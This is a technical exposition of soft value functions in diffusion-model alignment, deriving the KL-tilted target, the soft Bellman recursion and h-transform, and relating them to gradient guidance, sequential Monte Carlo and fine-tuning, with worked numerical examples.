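# Soft value functions in diffusion alignment: the quantity behind guidance, decoding and reward fine-tuning

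## Diffusion models, rewards and the tilted target

A diffusion model generates a sample, most often an image, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how people also generate protein structures and small molecules this way. Training makes the model imitate its data, which is often not quite what a user wants. For example, an image can be typical of the training set and still leave out half the prompt. For these models, alignment means adapting the sampler so that its outputs get a higher reward while staying close to what the pretrained model would have produced.

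The usual target is the pretrained distribution with each sample's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is positive, and then rescaled to sum to one. Sampling from it is hard because a diffusion model builds its output gradually and the reward applies only to the finished sample.

### Noising and denoising

Write x_0 for a clean sample. Training starts by spoiling it:

x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t ε

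Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to T (pure or nearly pure noise). The coefficient a_t scales the original sample and b_t scales the noise. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) uses two common schedules. One keeps a_t = 1 and lets the noise variance b_t² grow; the other keeps a_t² + b_t² = 1, so the signal shrinks as the noise grows. Flow-matching models, a closely related family that includes the image generator FLUX, follow the same rule with a_t = 1 − t and b_t = t, where t runs from 0 to 1. Many image systems apply the same mathematics to a latent, a compressed code that a decoder later turns into pixels.

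Generation runs in reverse. The sampler draws x_T from a Gaussian, then draws each x_{t−1} from a transition p(x_{t−1} | x_t) until it reaches x_0. Multiplying the transitions together and integrating over the intermediate states gives the pretrained distribution p(x_0). In the standard construction, each transition is a Gaussian whose mean is a weighted sum of the current state and a neural network's estimate of the clean sample. Uehara and colleagues define the network's training loss as the squared distance between its estimate and the true x_0, with a weight for each noise level. The Gaussian transition is an approximation because, as Lu points out, the exact reverse transition need not be Gaussian, though the mismatch shrinks as the steps get smaller.

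Many different clean samples could have led to the same noisy state. Bayes' rule gives their probabilities:

p(x_0 | x_t) ∝ N(x_t; a_t x_0, b_t² I) · p(x_0)

where N(x; m, b² I) is the Gaussian density at x with mean m and variance b² in every coordinate. This distribution is the denoising posterior. Close to T it is almost as broad as p itself, since the state carries little information; close to 0 it has usually shrunk around one image. With a perfect network and fine enough steps, running the random chain from x_t down to a clean sample amounts to one draw from this posterior. With a real network the match is only approximate.

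Deterministic samplers, which flow-matching models generally use, follow a differential equation that reproduces the right distribution at every noise level. But they map each x_t to exactly one x_0, so a single run from x_t is not a draw from the denoising posterior.

### The score and Tweedie's formula

Let p_t be the density of noisy states at level t. Its score is the gradient ∇ log p_t(x), a vector that points towards more probable noisy states. Knowing the score is equivalent to knowing the mean of the denoising posterior. Lu gives the full proof in three steps.

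The density of noisy states is a mixture of Gaussians, one around each scaled clean sample:

p_t(x) = ∫ N(x; a_t x_0, b_t² I) p(x_0) dx_0

Differentiating a Gaussian in x returns the same Gaussian times (a_t x_0 − x)/b_t², so

∇p_t(x) = ∫ [(a_t x_0 − x)/b_t²] N(x; a_t x_0, b_t² I) p(x_0) dx_0

Now divide by p_t(x). By Bayes' rule, the Gaussian times p(x_0) over p_t(x) is exactly the denoising posterior, so the right-hand side becomes a posterior average: ∇ log p_t(x) = (a_t E[x_0 | x_t = x] − x)/b_t². Rearranged, this is Tweedie's formula:

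E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + b_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / a_t

The statistician Herbert Robbins credited the identity to Maurice Tweedie in 1956, according to *Tweedie Calculus* (2026). Statisticians liked it because it gives the posterior mean from the density of the noisy observations alone, so they didn't have to recover the clean distribution. In diffusion models, the identity lets one network provide both the posterior mean and the score. The posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error, which *Noise2Score* (2021) uses for image denoising. A network trained with the squared-error loss above therefore learns to output E[x_0 | x_t], and the identity converts that output into the score.

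*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the mean as the average over "all plausible clean signals", but an average of several plausible signals may not itself be plausible.

Take the simplest case with two peaks. Let x_0 be a single number, −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let a_t = 1 and b_t = 1. Bayes' rule puts the probability of +1 at 1/(1 + exp(−2x_t)), and the posterior mean works out as tanh(x_t). At x_t = 0 both values are equally likely and the mean is 0, a value that the clean data never take. At x_t = 0.5 the probability of +1 is 73% and the mean is 0.46, which no clean sample equals either. Lower the noise to b_t = 0.3 and the same x_t = 0.5 gives a mean of 0.99997, so the problem has practically gone. (A state at exactly 0 would still be ambiguous, but at that noise level such states are rare: the density there is under a hundredth of its value at the peaks.)

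The same thing happens with images, in more dimensions. Suppose a heavily noised state could have come from an image of a dog facing left or one of a dog facing right. The posterior mean is then a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two, so a reward model applied to it scores an image the sampler would never produce.

### What a reward model scores

A reward model for images takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists agreement with the prompt, aesthetics, human preference and physical consistency as qualities that such numbers encode. In protein design, the reward may be predicted stability or a binding affinity from a physics simulation.

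Preference rewards are learned from people's choices between pairs of images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer image x to image y, for the same prompt, is σ(r(x) − r(y)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Fitting r to the choices gives a function that scores one image at a time. Under this model, people prefer an image whose reward is one unit higher 73% of the time. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences in reward. The same will hold for the tilted distribution. For a sense of current scale, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, fitted their preference reward to about 5 million votes on images from more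 than 100 models.

Voters judge finished images and users receive them, so a reward naturally belongs to x_0. Yu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, stopped FLUX.1-dev partway through denoising, decoded its current estimate of the clean image and scored it with ordinary reward models. The rankings disagreed with those of the finished images. Simple, cartoonish pictures with strong edges scored higher because their fine detail was already in place, while softer images that might have ended up richer scored lower.

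One exception is *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which builds a reward model that accepts noisy inputs directly. The model is still usually used to judge a clean sample, by evaluating the sample at a low noise level or at several levels together.

### The objective and its maximiser

Maximising the reward alone can make images worse. Ban and colleagues optimised the image model FLUX.2-dev directly against a preference reward, trying both their own and the public PickScore. The reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Exploits included unrequested garbled text and a drift towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists brightness, contrast and saturation as other superficial features that a generator can exploit. A learned reward is most trustworthy near the images it was fitted to, which is a reason to penalise distance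 from them.

The standard objective does so with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution q over clean samples,

J(q) = E_q[r(x_0)] − β KL(q ‖ p), with KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(q(x_0)/p(x_0))]

The divergence is zero when q equals the pretrained distribution p, positive otherwise, and infinite if q assigns positive probability to outputs that p never produces. The temperature β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

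The maximiser has a closed form, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) has about the shortest proof. Define the tilted distribution

p*(x_0) = p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(r(x_0)/β)]

and assume that Z is finite. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log Z + β log(p*/p). Put this into J:

J(q) = β log Z + β E_q[log(p*/p)] − β E_q[log(q/p)] = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p*)

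The term β log Z does not depend on q, and the remaining divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p*. So the tilted distribution p* is the unique maximiser, and the objective's maximum value is β log E_p[exp(r/β)].

All of this applies beyond diffusion. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Conditional generation is a special case. If r(x_0) = log p(y | x_0) for some label y, and β = 1, then the tilted distribution is p(x_0 | y) by Bayes' rule.

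As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every sample, so the target approaches the pretrained distribution. As β falls to zero, the target concentrates on the highest-reward samples "within the support" of the pretrained distribution, in the words of *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026). Tilting can make a rare image common, but an image with zero probability under the pretrained model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

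### Three images

Suppose a pretrained model can produce only three images for the prompt "a red bicycle against a blue door", with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Image A has a bicycle and no door, image B has both in drab colours, and image C matches the prompt fully. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.25 × e = 0.68 and 0.05 × e² = 0.37, which sum to Z = 1.75. At β = 0.25 the probabilities are instead multiplied by 1, e⁴ ≈ 55 and e⁸ ≈ 2,981.

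| | Pretrained | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A (reward 0) | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.004 |
| Image B (reward 1) | 0.250 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Image C (reward 2) | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.912 |
| Expected reward | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| KL from pretrained | 0 | 0.25 | 2.54 |

At β = 1 the bad image is still the most common one, although the expected reward has more than doubled. Always returning image C would give a divergence of log(1/0.05) = 3.00 and score 2 − 3.00 = −1.00 on the objective, compared with 0.56 for the tilted distribution and 0.35 for the unchanged model. At β = 0.25 the penalty for the same divergence is a quarter as large, so always returning C scores 1.25, close to the optimum of 1.27.

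A small β also magnifies errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates image C by half a point, the image's weight rises by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.25.

### Rewards come last, choices come first

With three images, the target can be computed by hand. With a diffusion model, the direct method is to generate many finished samples, weight each by exp(r/β) and resample according to the weights. Lu shows that this is exact in the limit of many samples but wasteful when high rewards are rare, because a few samples then carry almost all the weight. Even in the toy example at β = 0.25, a hundred draws have an effective sample size of about six. Finding an image that the pretrained model produces once in a million attempts would take about a million samples, which is impractical.

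The alternative is to steer during denoising, but the reward is defined only on finished samples. In the two-peaked example at noise level b_t = 1, a state at 0 ends at +1 half of the time, while a state at 0.5 does so 73% of the time. If the reward favours +1, a good sampler should prefer the move to 0.5. But the reward function cannot rank the two states, because it assigns values only to −1 and +1.

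Early denoising steps also seem to matter most. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) tracked predicted reward during denoising for 256 prompts and found the largest changes in the early steps, where the image's composition takes shape. The method scores an estimate of the clean image at each step, so some of the change may come from the estimates getting sharper. These estimates are weakest in the early steps, when noise is high, and *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one-step predictions of the clean image as often inaccurate there.

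Steering towards the tilted distribution therefore requires a number for every noisy state that summarizes the rewards of all the clean samples the state could still become. The steering is exact when this number is the soft value, β log E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t], where the expectation is over the denoising posterior.

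## The soft value function and why exact tilted sampling uses it

The soft value of a noisy state x_t is

V_t(x_t) = β log E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t]

with the expectation over the denoising posterior, that is, over the clean samples x_t could still become. A finished image has only one such sample, itself, so V_0 = r. A state of pure noise rules nothing out, and its value is β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is also the maximum of the KL-penalised objective.

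The temperature β controls how strongly the soft value favors high rewards. With a large β, it approaches the ordinary expected reward, and as β falls to zero, it approaches the highest reward still reachable. In the two-peaked example at noise level b_t = 1, suppose +1 has a reward of 1, −1 has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The soft value is then log(0.5 + 0.5e) = 0.62 at state 0 and 0.81 at state 0.5.

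Much of the literature works with the h-function, h_t = exp(V_t/β). It is easier to handle in proofs because it is a conditional expectation, without the logarithm in V_t.

### From the last step back to the first

The reward fixes the value at t = 0, and the values at noisier levels follow one step at a time. The denoising chain is Markov: given x_{t−1}, the earlier state x_t adds no information about how the run will end. So the average over endings splits into two stages, first over the endings of each possible x_{t−1} and then over x_{t−1} itself:

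exp(V_t(x_t)/β) = E[ E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_{t−1}] | x_t ] = ∫ p(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/β) dx_{t−1}

This is the soft Bellman recursion. It differs from the recursion for an ordinary expected reward only in averaging exp(V/β) instead of V.

Now multiply each pretrained transition by exp(V_{t−1}/β), so that the sampler favours next steps with high values. The result has to integrate to one, and by the recursion the normalising constant is exactly exp(V_t(x_t)/β). That gives the optimal kernel:

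p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp((V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t))/β)

To see where a chain of these kernels leads, multiply them together from T down to 0. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first and the last:

∏ p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) = ∏ p(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp((r(x_0) − V_T(x_T))/β)

If the starting noise is drawn from p(x_T) exp(V_T(x_T)/β)/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(r/β)] as before, the remaining V_T cancels too. The probability of a whole path is then its pretrained probability times exp(r(x_0)/β)/Z. Integrating over the noisy states leaves p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β)/Z, which is the tilted distribution.

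Uehara and colleagues give this theorem in their 2025 tutorial. They treat the draw of x_T as one more transition, so their version includes the reweighted start. The proof doesn't require Gaussian steps, so the theorem also holds for diffusion models that generate protein sequences by filling in masked tokens.

In the example of the three bicycle images, suppose that denoising passes through one of two noisy states, U or W. The pretrained model reaches U 80% of the time and W 20% of the time. From U, it produces image A with probability 0.8 and image B with probability 0.2. From W, it produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The overall probabilities of A, B and C are then the original 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

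At β = 0.25, the h-function is 0.8 + 0.2 × 55 ≈ 12 at U and 0.30 + 0.45 × 55 + 0.25 × 2,981 ≈ 770 at W. The optimal first step therefore goes to W with probability 0.94, and the optimal second step from W produces image C with probability 0.97. Multiplying these gives image C a probability of 0.91, which matches the value computed directly from the tilted distribution. If the first step used the ordinary expected rewards instead, 0.20 for U and 0.95 for W, 83% of runs would reach W and image C would make up 81% of the output.

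The kernel is also optimal in the sense that, given x_t, it maximises E_q[V_{t−1}] − β KL(q ‖ p(· | x_t)) over all distributions q for the next state. This is the alignment objective with V_{t−1} as the reward and one pretrained transition as the reference. Its maximum is V_t(x_t). So V_t(x_t) is the highest expected reward that any continuation from x_t can achieve after subtracting β times the total KL divergence over the remaining steps.

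### The score shifts by the gradient of the value

Even with an exact V_t, the optimal kernel is awkward to sample from, since a Gaussian times exp(V_{t−1}/β) is usually not Gaussian. Small steps remove most of the difficulty. Over a short step the value is nearly linear in x_{t−1}, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its mean and leaves its variance alone. If the pretrained transition has mean μ and variance σ_t² in every coordinate, completing the square gives

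p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) ≈ N(x_{t−1}; μ + σ_t² ∇V_t(x_t)/β, σ_t² I)

The same correction appears in the distributions of noisy states. Run the cancellation argument only down to level t and integrate over the noisier states:

p*_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) exp(V_t(x_t)/β) / Z

At t = 0 this is the tilted distribution itself. At every other level it is the pretrained distribution of noisy states with the soft value in place of the reward, and Z is the same throughout. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes Z:

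∇ log p*_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇V_t(x_t)/β

So a sampler for the tilted distribution is the pretrained sampler with its score shifted by ∇V_t/β, which equals ∇ log h_t. Probabilists call this change to a process Doob's h-transform. (The tutorial's continuous-time theorem prints the gradient of log V_t, but its V_t is already a logarithm, so the second log appears to be a slip.)

The score of the tilted distribution over clean samples is ∇ log p + ∇r/β. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, point out that adding ∇r(x_t)/β instead of using the value has no justification before the final step. V_t equals r only at that step.

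### A case with an exact answer

V_t has a simple formula when the denoising posterior is Gaussian and the reward is quadratic. Let x_0 be a single number with posterior N(m, s²), and let the reward be −(x_0 − a)², which is highest at a target a. Completing the square inside the Gaussian integral gives

E[exp(−(x_0 − a)²/β) | x_t] = (1 + 2s²/β)^(−1/2) · exp(−(m − a)²/(β + 2s²))

and therefore

V_t = −(m − a)²/(1 + 2s²/β) − (β/2) log(1 + 2s²/β)

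The first term penalizes the distance between the posterior mean and the target. This penalty is reduced because some of the posterior lies closer to the target than its mean does. The second term penalizes the spread of the posterior. With m = 0, s² = 1, a = 2 and β = 1, the value is −4/3 − ½ log 3 ≈ −1.88. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, use the many-dimensional version of this case to study guidance because it lets them compare an approximate sampler with an exact one.

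A model with pretrained distribution N(0, 2), a_t = 1 and b_t² = 2 gives these numbers at the state x_t = 0. The posterior is N(x_t/2, 1), so m = 0 and s² = 1 there, and V_t(x_t) = −(x_t/2 − 2)²/3 − 0.55. The slope of V_t at x_t = 0 is 2/3, which should equal the shift in the score.

We can check this independently using the tilted distribution. Multiplying N(0, 2) by exp(−(x − 2)²) gives N(1.6, 0.4), and noising that gives N(1.6, 2.4), whose score at 0 is 1.6/2.4 = 2/3. The pretrained noisy distribution is N(0, 4), whose score at 0 is 0. The difference is 2/3, as predicted.

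### Why the starting noise matters

The proof required the starting noise to come from p(x_T) exp(V_T(x_T)/β)/Z. Most samplers draw it from an ordinary Gaussian. If such a sampler then follows the optimal kernels, the last V_T no longer cancels, and the joint distribution of start and finish is

p(x_0, x_T) exp((r(x_0) − V_T(x_T))/β)

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls the result the initial value function bias. Each starting point leads to the right distribution of endings, but promising starting points turn up no more often than before.

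The resulting error can be large. If U and W in the bicycle example are two starting noises instead of intermediate states, an ordinary start puts 80% of runs at U, which cannot lead to image C. C then makes up 19% of the output instead of 91%.

With a deterministic sampler, x_T determines x_0, so V_T(x_T) equals r(x_0), the exponent is zero and the reward has no effect. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that language models don't have this problem because they have no starting noise.

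One remedy is to use a memoryless generating process, meaning one in which x_T and x_0 are independent. Every starting point then has the same soft value, β log Z, so the ordinary Gaussian is already the correct starting distribution. Whether a process is memoryless depends on how much noise the sampler adds during sampling.

For a flow-matching model with a_t = 1 − t and b_t = t, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derive a noise variance of 2t/(1 − t) per unit of time. The variance is infinite at the noisy end, which erases the starting point, and falls to zero as the image forms. The continuous-time form of DDPM, the original diffusion sampler, also erases the starting point. DDIM, its common deterministic variant, does not, and neither do the differential equations that flow models normally follow. When the same team fine-tuned a one-dimensional flow model, constant noise produced visibly wrong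 distributions, while this memoryless schedule recovered the tilted distribution.

This schedule also matters for the definition of V_t. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) verifies that, under this schedule, the clean samples a sampler reaches from x_t follow the denoising posterior given by the noising rule. Under other schedules, these samples have a different distribution, so averaging exp(r/β) over them gives a different function.

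A deterministic sampler can still generate from the tilted distribution if its correction uses the value defined by the denoising posterior. Noise is needed only to define this value. For the deterministic sampler, Potaptchik and colleagues add σ² ∇V_t/(2β), half of the stochastic correction, to the flow's velocity, where σ² is the memoryless noise variance.

Independence alone allows many noise schedules. Under the condition that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove, the flow model is still memoryless if the variance above is multiplied by any positive constant. A theorem in the same paper shows that only the unscaled version lets a user fine-tune with one noise schedule and sample with any other. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a model trained on a non-memoryless schedule must keep using that schedule afterwards.

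*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports that implementations have to clip the infinite early noise and take smaller steps, and argues that this noise can weaken the reward signal because effort goes to very noisy states. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) uses a scaled-down version of the noise that stays memoryless. This improves stability but, by the theorem above, loses the guarantee for other samplers.

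The other remedy is to learn the tilted initial distribution. Uehara and colleagues (2024) train a second diffusion process, run before the usual denoising, to turn a fixed point into a sample of the reweighted noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this only moves the work elsewhere and needs an additional model.

The 2024 paper tested its method on short DNA sequences whose true binding activity was known, so the results could be scored on both the true activity and the learned reward. The full method scored 0.989 on the learned reward and 0.88 on the true activity. Removing the KL penalty and the learned start raised the first score to 1.0 but lowered the second to 0.76. This supports aiming for the tilted distribution, but because both parts were removed at once, it doesn't show how much the learned start contributed.

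### Does exact sampling need the soft value?

One large class of samplers uses the soft value function V_t, even if their designers never considered values. These samplers' states follow the tilted noisy distributions p*_t at every noise level. Since p*_t/p_t = exp(V_t/β)/Z, those distributions determine V_t up to a constant. Subtracting the pretrained score from the sampler's score gives ∇V_t/β.

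But a sampler can reach the tilted distribution without passing through those intermediate ones. Rejection sampling is the simplest example. It generates a finished image with the pretrained model and keeps it with probability exp((r(x_0) − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward. The kept images follow the tilted distribution exactly, and the method needs only finished images and their rewards.

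The drawback of this method is that it discards many images. On average it needs exp(r_max/β)/Z attempts for each image it keeps. In the bicycle example, where r_max = 2, that is about 4 attempts at β = 1 and 18 at β = 0.25.

The soft value is still there for anyone who looks at the discarded runs. Among all runs that pass through x_t, the fraction that ends in acceptance is

E[exp((r(x_0) − r_max)/β) | x_t] = exp((V_t(x_t) − r_max)/β)

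which is the h-function times a constant. In the example, 26% of runs through W survive at β = 0.25, compared with 0.4% of runs through U. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, prove a general version: for any target whose density is at most a fixed multiple of the pretrained density, conditioning the denoising process on acceptance produces that target. So the h-transform does the same job as rejection sampling, but it steers each run towards acceptance instead of throwing away the failures.

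Sequential Monte Carlo can weight and resample partly denoised samples using inaccurate estimates of the soft value function. It still converges to the tilted distribution as the number of samples grows, provided that the weights along each path multiply to exp(r(x_0)/β), up to a constant factor. More accurate estimates reduce the number of samples it needs.

Retraining is different again. Weight every clean training sample by exp(r/β), keep the noising rule, and train a denoiser with the usual squared-error loss. (This assumes that the pretrained model matches its training data.) The network's best prediction is now the posterior mean under the tilted distribution:

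E*[x_0 | x_t] = E[x_0 exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t] / E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t]

Tweedie's formula turns this mean into the score of p*_t, which is the pretrained score plus ∇V_t/β. In the Gaussian example, at x_t = 0, the old network outputs 0 and the new one would output 4/3. With a_t = 1 and b_t² = 2, that difference again gives a score shift of 2/3.

This works because tilting changes how often each clean sample occurs but not the distribution of its noised versions. Uehara and colleagues (2024) prove this property for the optimal process. The training code has no explicit value term, but the trained network contains the value's gradient. At a small β, the method has the same weakness as reweighting finished samples.

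Exact sampling therefore requires V_t only if the sampler follows the tilted noisy distributions, in which case the requirement comes from a mathematical identity. Other approaches avoid V_t, but the target is still hard to sample. According to work that Dandapanthula and Boffi cite, sampling it exactly is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards.

### Changing the target instead

The exponential in V_t comes from the KL penalty, so V_t may not have one under a different penalty. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) extends the theory to f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ that includes KL.

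Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, go further and penalise movement. Their method, Wasserstein-tilted flow maps, starts from a deterministic flow and defines c(x, y) as the least effort needed to steer that flow from starting noise x to output y, where effort is half the squared change in velocity, added up over time. They prove that the best policy sends each starting noise x to the output y that maximises r(y)/β − c(x, y).

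This avoids the soft value, because there is no average over endings left to take, but it still requires look-ahead. Its value function is the final reward divided by β, minus the remaining steering cost, under the best control, and the gradient of that function is still the optimal correction. Mammadov and colleagues identify their problem as a rescaled limit of the stochastic one as the noise goes to zero.

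The method does not sample from the tilted distribution. In the simplest case, the pretrained flow maps each noise sample x ~ N(0, 1) to itself, and steering from x to y carries a penalty of (y − x)²/2. With the reward −(y − 2)² and β = 1, the best destination is y = (x + 4)/3, so the outputs follow N(4/3, 1/9). The tilted distribution is N(4/3, 1/3), which has the same mean but three times the variance.

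Tilting also preserves the pretrained proportions among equally rewarded images, while transport can change them. This is a reason to prefer tilting when the goal is to keep the pretrained model's variety at each level of reward. Transport may well be preferable when the goal is to improve each sample with a small adjustment.

### Older names for the same function

The mathematics is much older than diffusion models. Doob's transform describes how a random process behaves given some fact about how it ends. Zhu and colleagues use it in nearly that form. If the condition is that the final reward exceeds a threshold, h_t(x_t) is the probability that a run now at x_t will meet it.

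The link to control theory comes from Dai Pra (1991), which Potaptchik and colleagues cite for the result that the gradient of the value function gives the best correction to the process. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues credit Kappen (2005) with the formula that writes the value of the optimally controlled process as an average over the uncontrolled one. This formula is useful for diffusion models because it defines V_t using only the pretrained model, so V_t can be defined without knowing the optimal sampler.

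Reinforcement learning researchers derived the same recursion by adding an entropy or KL term to the reward. "Soft" refers to the logarithm of averaged exponentials, a smooth approximation to a maximum. Statisticians encountered the function in particle filters, which track a hidden quantity by simulating many copies of it, weighting them by how well they fit the data and resampling. A filter that weights copies only by past data wastes many of them on paths that later data will rule out. Multiplying in a "twisting" function that estimates the fit to later data reduces this waste. The tutorial by Uehara and colleagues identifies soft values with these twisting functions, also called twisting potentials.

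*Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) credits Fan and Lee as the first to improve a pretrained diffusion model with a reward. The control paper by Uehara and colleagues followed in February 2024 and gave the tilted noisy distributions, the corrected starting distribution and the formula for the optimal drift, all in continuous time. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* uses discrete steps instead, because people build and run pretrained models that way.

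The 2025 tutorial also begins with discrete steps, and it presents gradient guidance, sequential Monte Carlo and value-based search as approximations to the same optimal kernel. Potaptchik and colleagues make a similar point about fine-tuning. The correction requires ∇V_t whether a sampler estimates that gradient at every step or training builds the correction into the network's weights.

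## Gradient guidance and the reward of the posterior mean

A sampler that follows the tilted noisy distributions needs ∇V_t at every step. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, computes it as the gradient of log p(y | x_t), using a classifier trained on images at every noise level. If the classifier is perfect, log p(y | x_t) is exactly the soft value for the reward log p(y | x_0) at β = 1.

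Most reward models, though, are trained only on clean images. CLIP, for example, is a model that scores how well an image matches a text. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) notes that an earlier team had to retrain CLIP from scratch on noisy images before using it for guidance.

An alternative that takes less compute is to predict the clean image, score the prediction and use the gradient of that score. This assigns a noisy state x_t the value r(E[x_0 | x_t]), the posterior-mean estimate. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022) used this estimate to build a sampler, usually called DPS, in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*. Bansal and colleagues' universal guidance applies the same idea to any differentiable reward.

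### One guided step

DPS was designed for inverse problems, where the goal is to recover plausible originals of an image from a degraded measurement y, such as a blurred copy. The measurement follows y = A(x_0) + noise, where A is a known degradation and the noise has standard deviation σ_y. The reward is the log-likelihood, −‖y − A(x_0)‖²/(2σ_y²) plus a constant. At β = 1, the tilted distribution is the distribution of originals given y.

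For a general reward, one guided step from x_t goes as follows:

1. Run the denoiser and use Tweedie's formula to get the predicted clean sample x̂_0 = E[x_0 | x_t].
2. Score x̂_0 with the reward model. If the diffusion model works on latents, decode x̂_0 into pixels first.
3. Backpropagate the score through the reward model, the decoder and the denoiser to get its gradient with respect to x_t.
4. Take the ordinary denoising step and add a multiple of this gradient.

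If r(x̂_0) were the soft value, the multiple would be σ_t²/β, as in the shifted Gaussian kernel. DPS instead uses a tuned constant divided by the current mismatch ‖y − A(x̂_0)‖, so the step doesn't grow with the mismatch or depend on σ_y.

Universal guidance adds the gradient to the network's noise prediction, which has the same effect as shifting the score. It scales the gradient by a constant w times b_t, so w takes the place of 1/β in the score. With Stable Diffusion, Bansal and colleagues set w to 6 for matching a style, 10 for CLIP, 100 for object positions, 400 for segmentation maps and 20,000 for faces. These losses have different units, so the values of w can't be compared as temperatures. The team tuned them by hand for each reward rather than deriving them from a target distribution.

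The backward pass through the denoiser has a simple meaning. Differentiating Tweedie's formula once more gives

∂x̂_0/∂x_t = (a_t/b_t²) Σ_t

where Σ_t is the covariance of the denoising posterior. Backpropagation therefore multiplies the reward gradient by Σ_t. Directions in which the possible clean samples differ keep a large gradient, and directions in which they all agree get none. This helps explain why Bansal and colleagues find that guidance can raise the match with the prompt and still keep images realistic.

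By Tweedie's formula, shifting the score also shifts the predicted clean sample. With the theoretical guidance strength 1/β, the prediction moves from x̂_0 to x̂_0 + Σ_t ∇r(x̂_0)/β, where ∇r is the reward's gradient with respect to the clean sample.

### Two replacements in one formula

Guidance replaces the soft value with the posterior-mean estimate, and it helps to split this into two moves:

β log E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t] → E[r(x_0) | x_t] → r(E[x_0 | x_t])

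The first move drops the exponential and the logarithm, which leaves the plain value. The second moves the average inside the reward.

Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write out both moves in *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, where a diffusion model generates robot actions and the reward is a critic that scores clean actions. Other accounts often don't separate the two. Uehara and colleagues define the soft value in their tutorial but justify r(x̂_0) only as an approximation to the plain value, so they leave the first move, from the soft value to the plain value, unstated. DPS makes both moves at once by replacing E[p(y | x_0) | x_t] with p(y | x̂_0).

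We can see the errors separately in the earlier quadratic example, where the posterior is N(m, s²) and the reward is −(x_0 − a)² with a = 2. The plain value is −(m − a)² − s², and the posterior-mean estimate is −(m − a)².

| Case | Soft value | Plain value | Posterior-mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0, s² = 1, β = 1 | −1.88 | −5 | −4 |
| m = 2, s² = 1, β = 1 | −0.55 | −1 | 0 |
| m = 0, s² = 1, β = 10 | −4.24 | −5 | −4 |
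| m = 0, s² = 0.01, β = 1 | −3.93 | −4.01 | −4 |

In the first row, the first replacement lowers the value by 3.12 and the second raises it by 1.

### From the soft value to the plain value

Expanding the logarithm of the averaged exponential in powers of 1/β gives the cumulant expansion:

V_t = E[r | x_t] + Var(r | x_t)/(2β) + κ_3/(6β²) + …

Here κ_3 is the third cumulant of the reward, E[(r − E[r])³], taken over the denoising posterior. The plain value keeps only the first term. By Jensen's inequality it never exceeds the soft value, and the two are equal only if every clean sample that x_t could become has the same reward.

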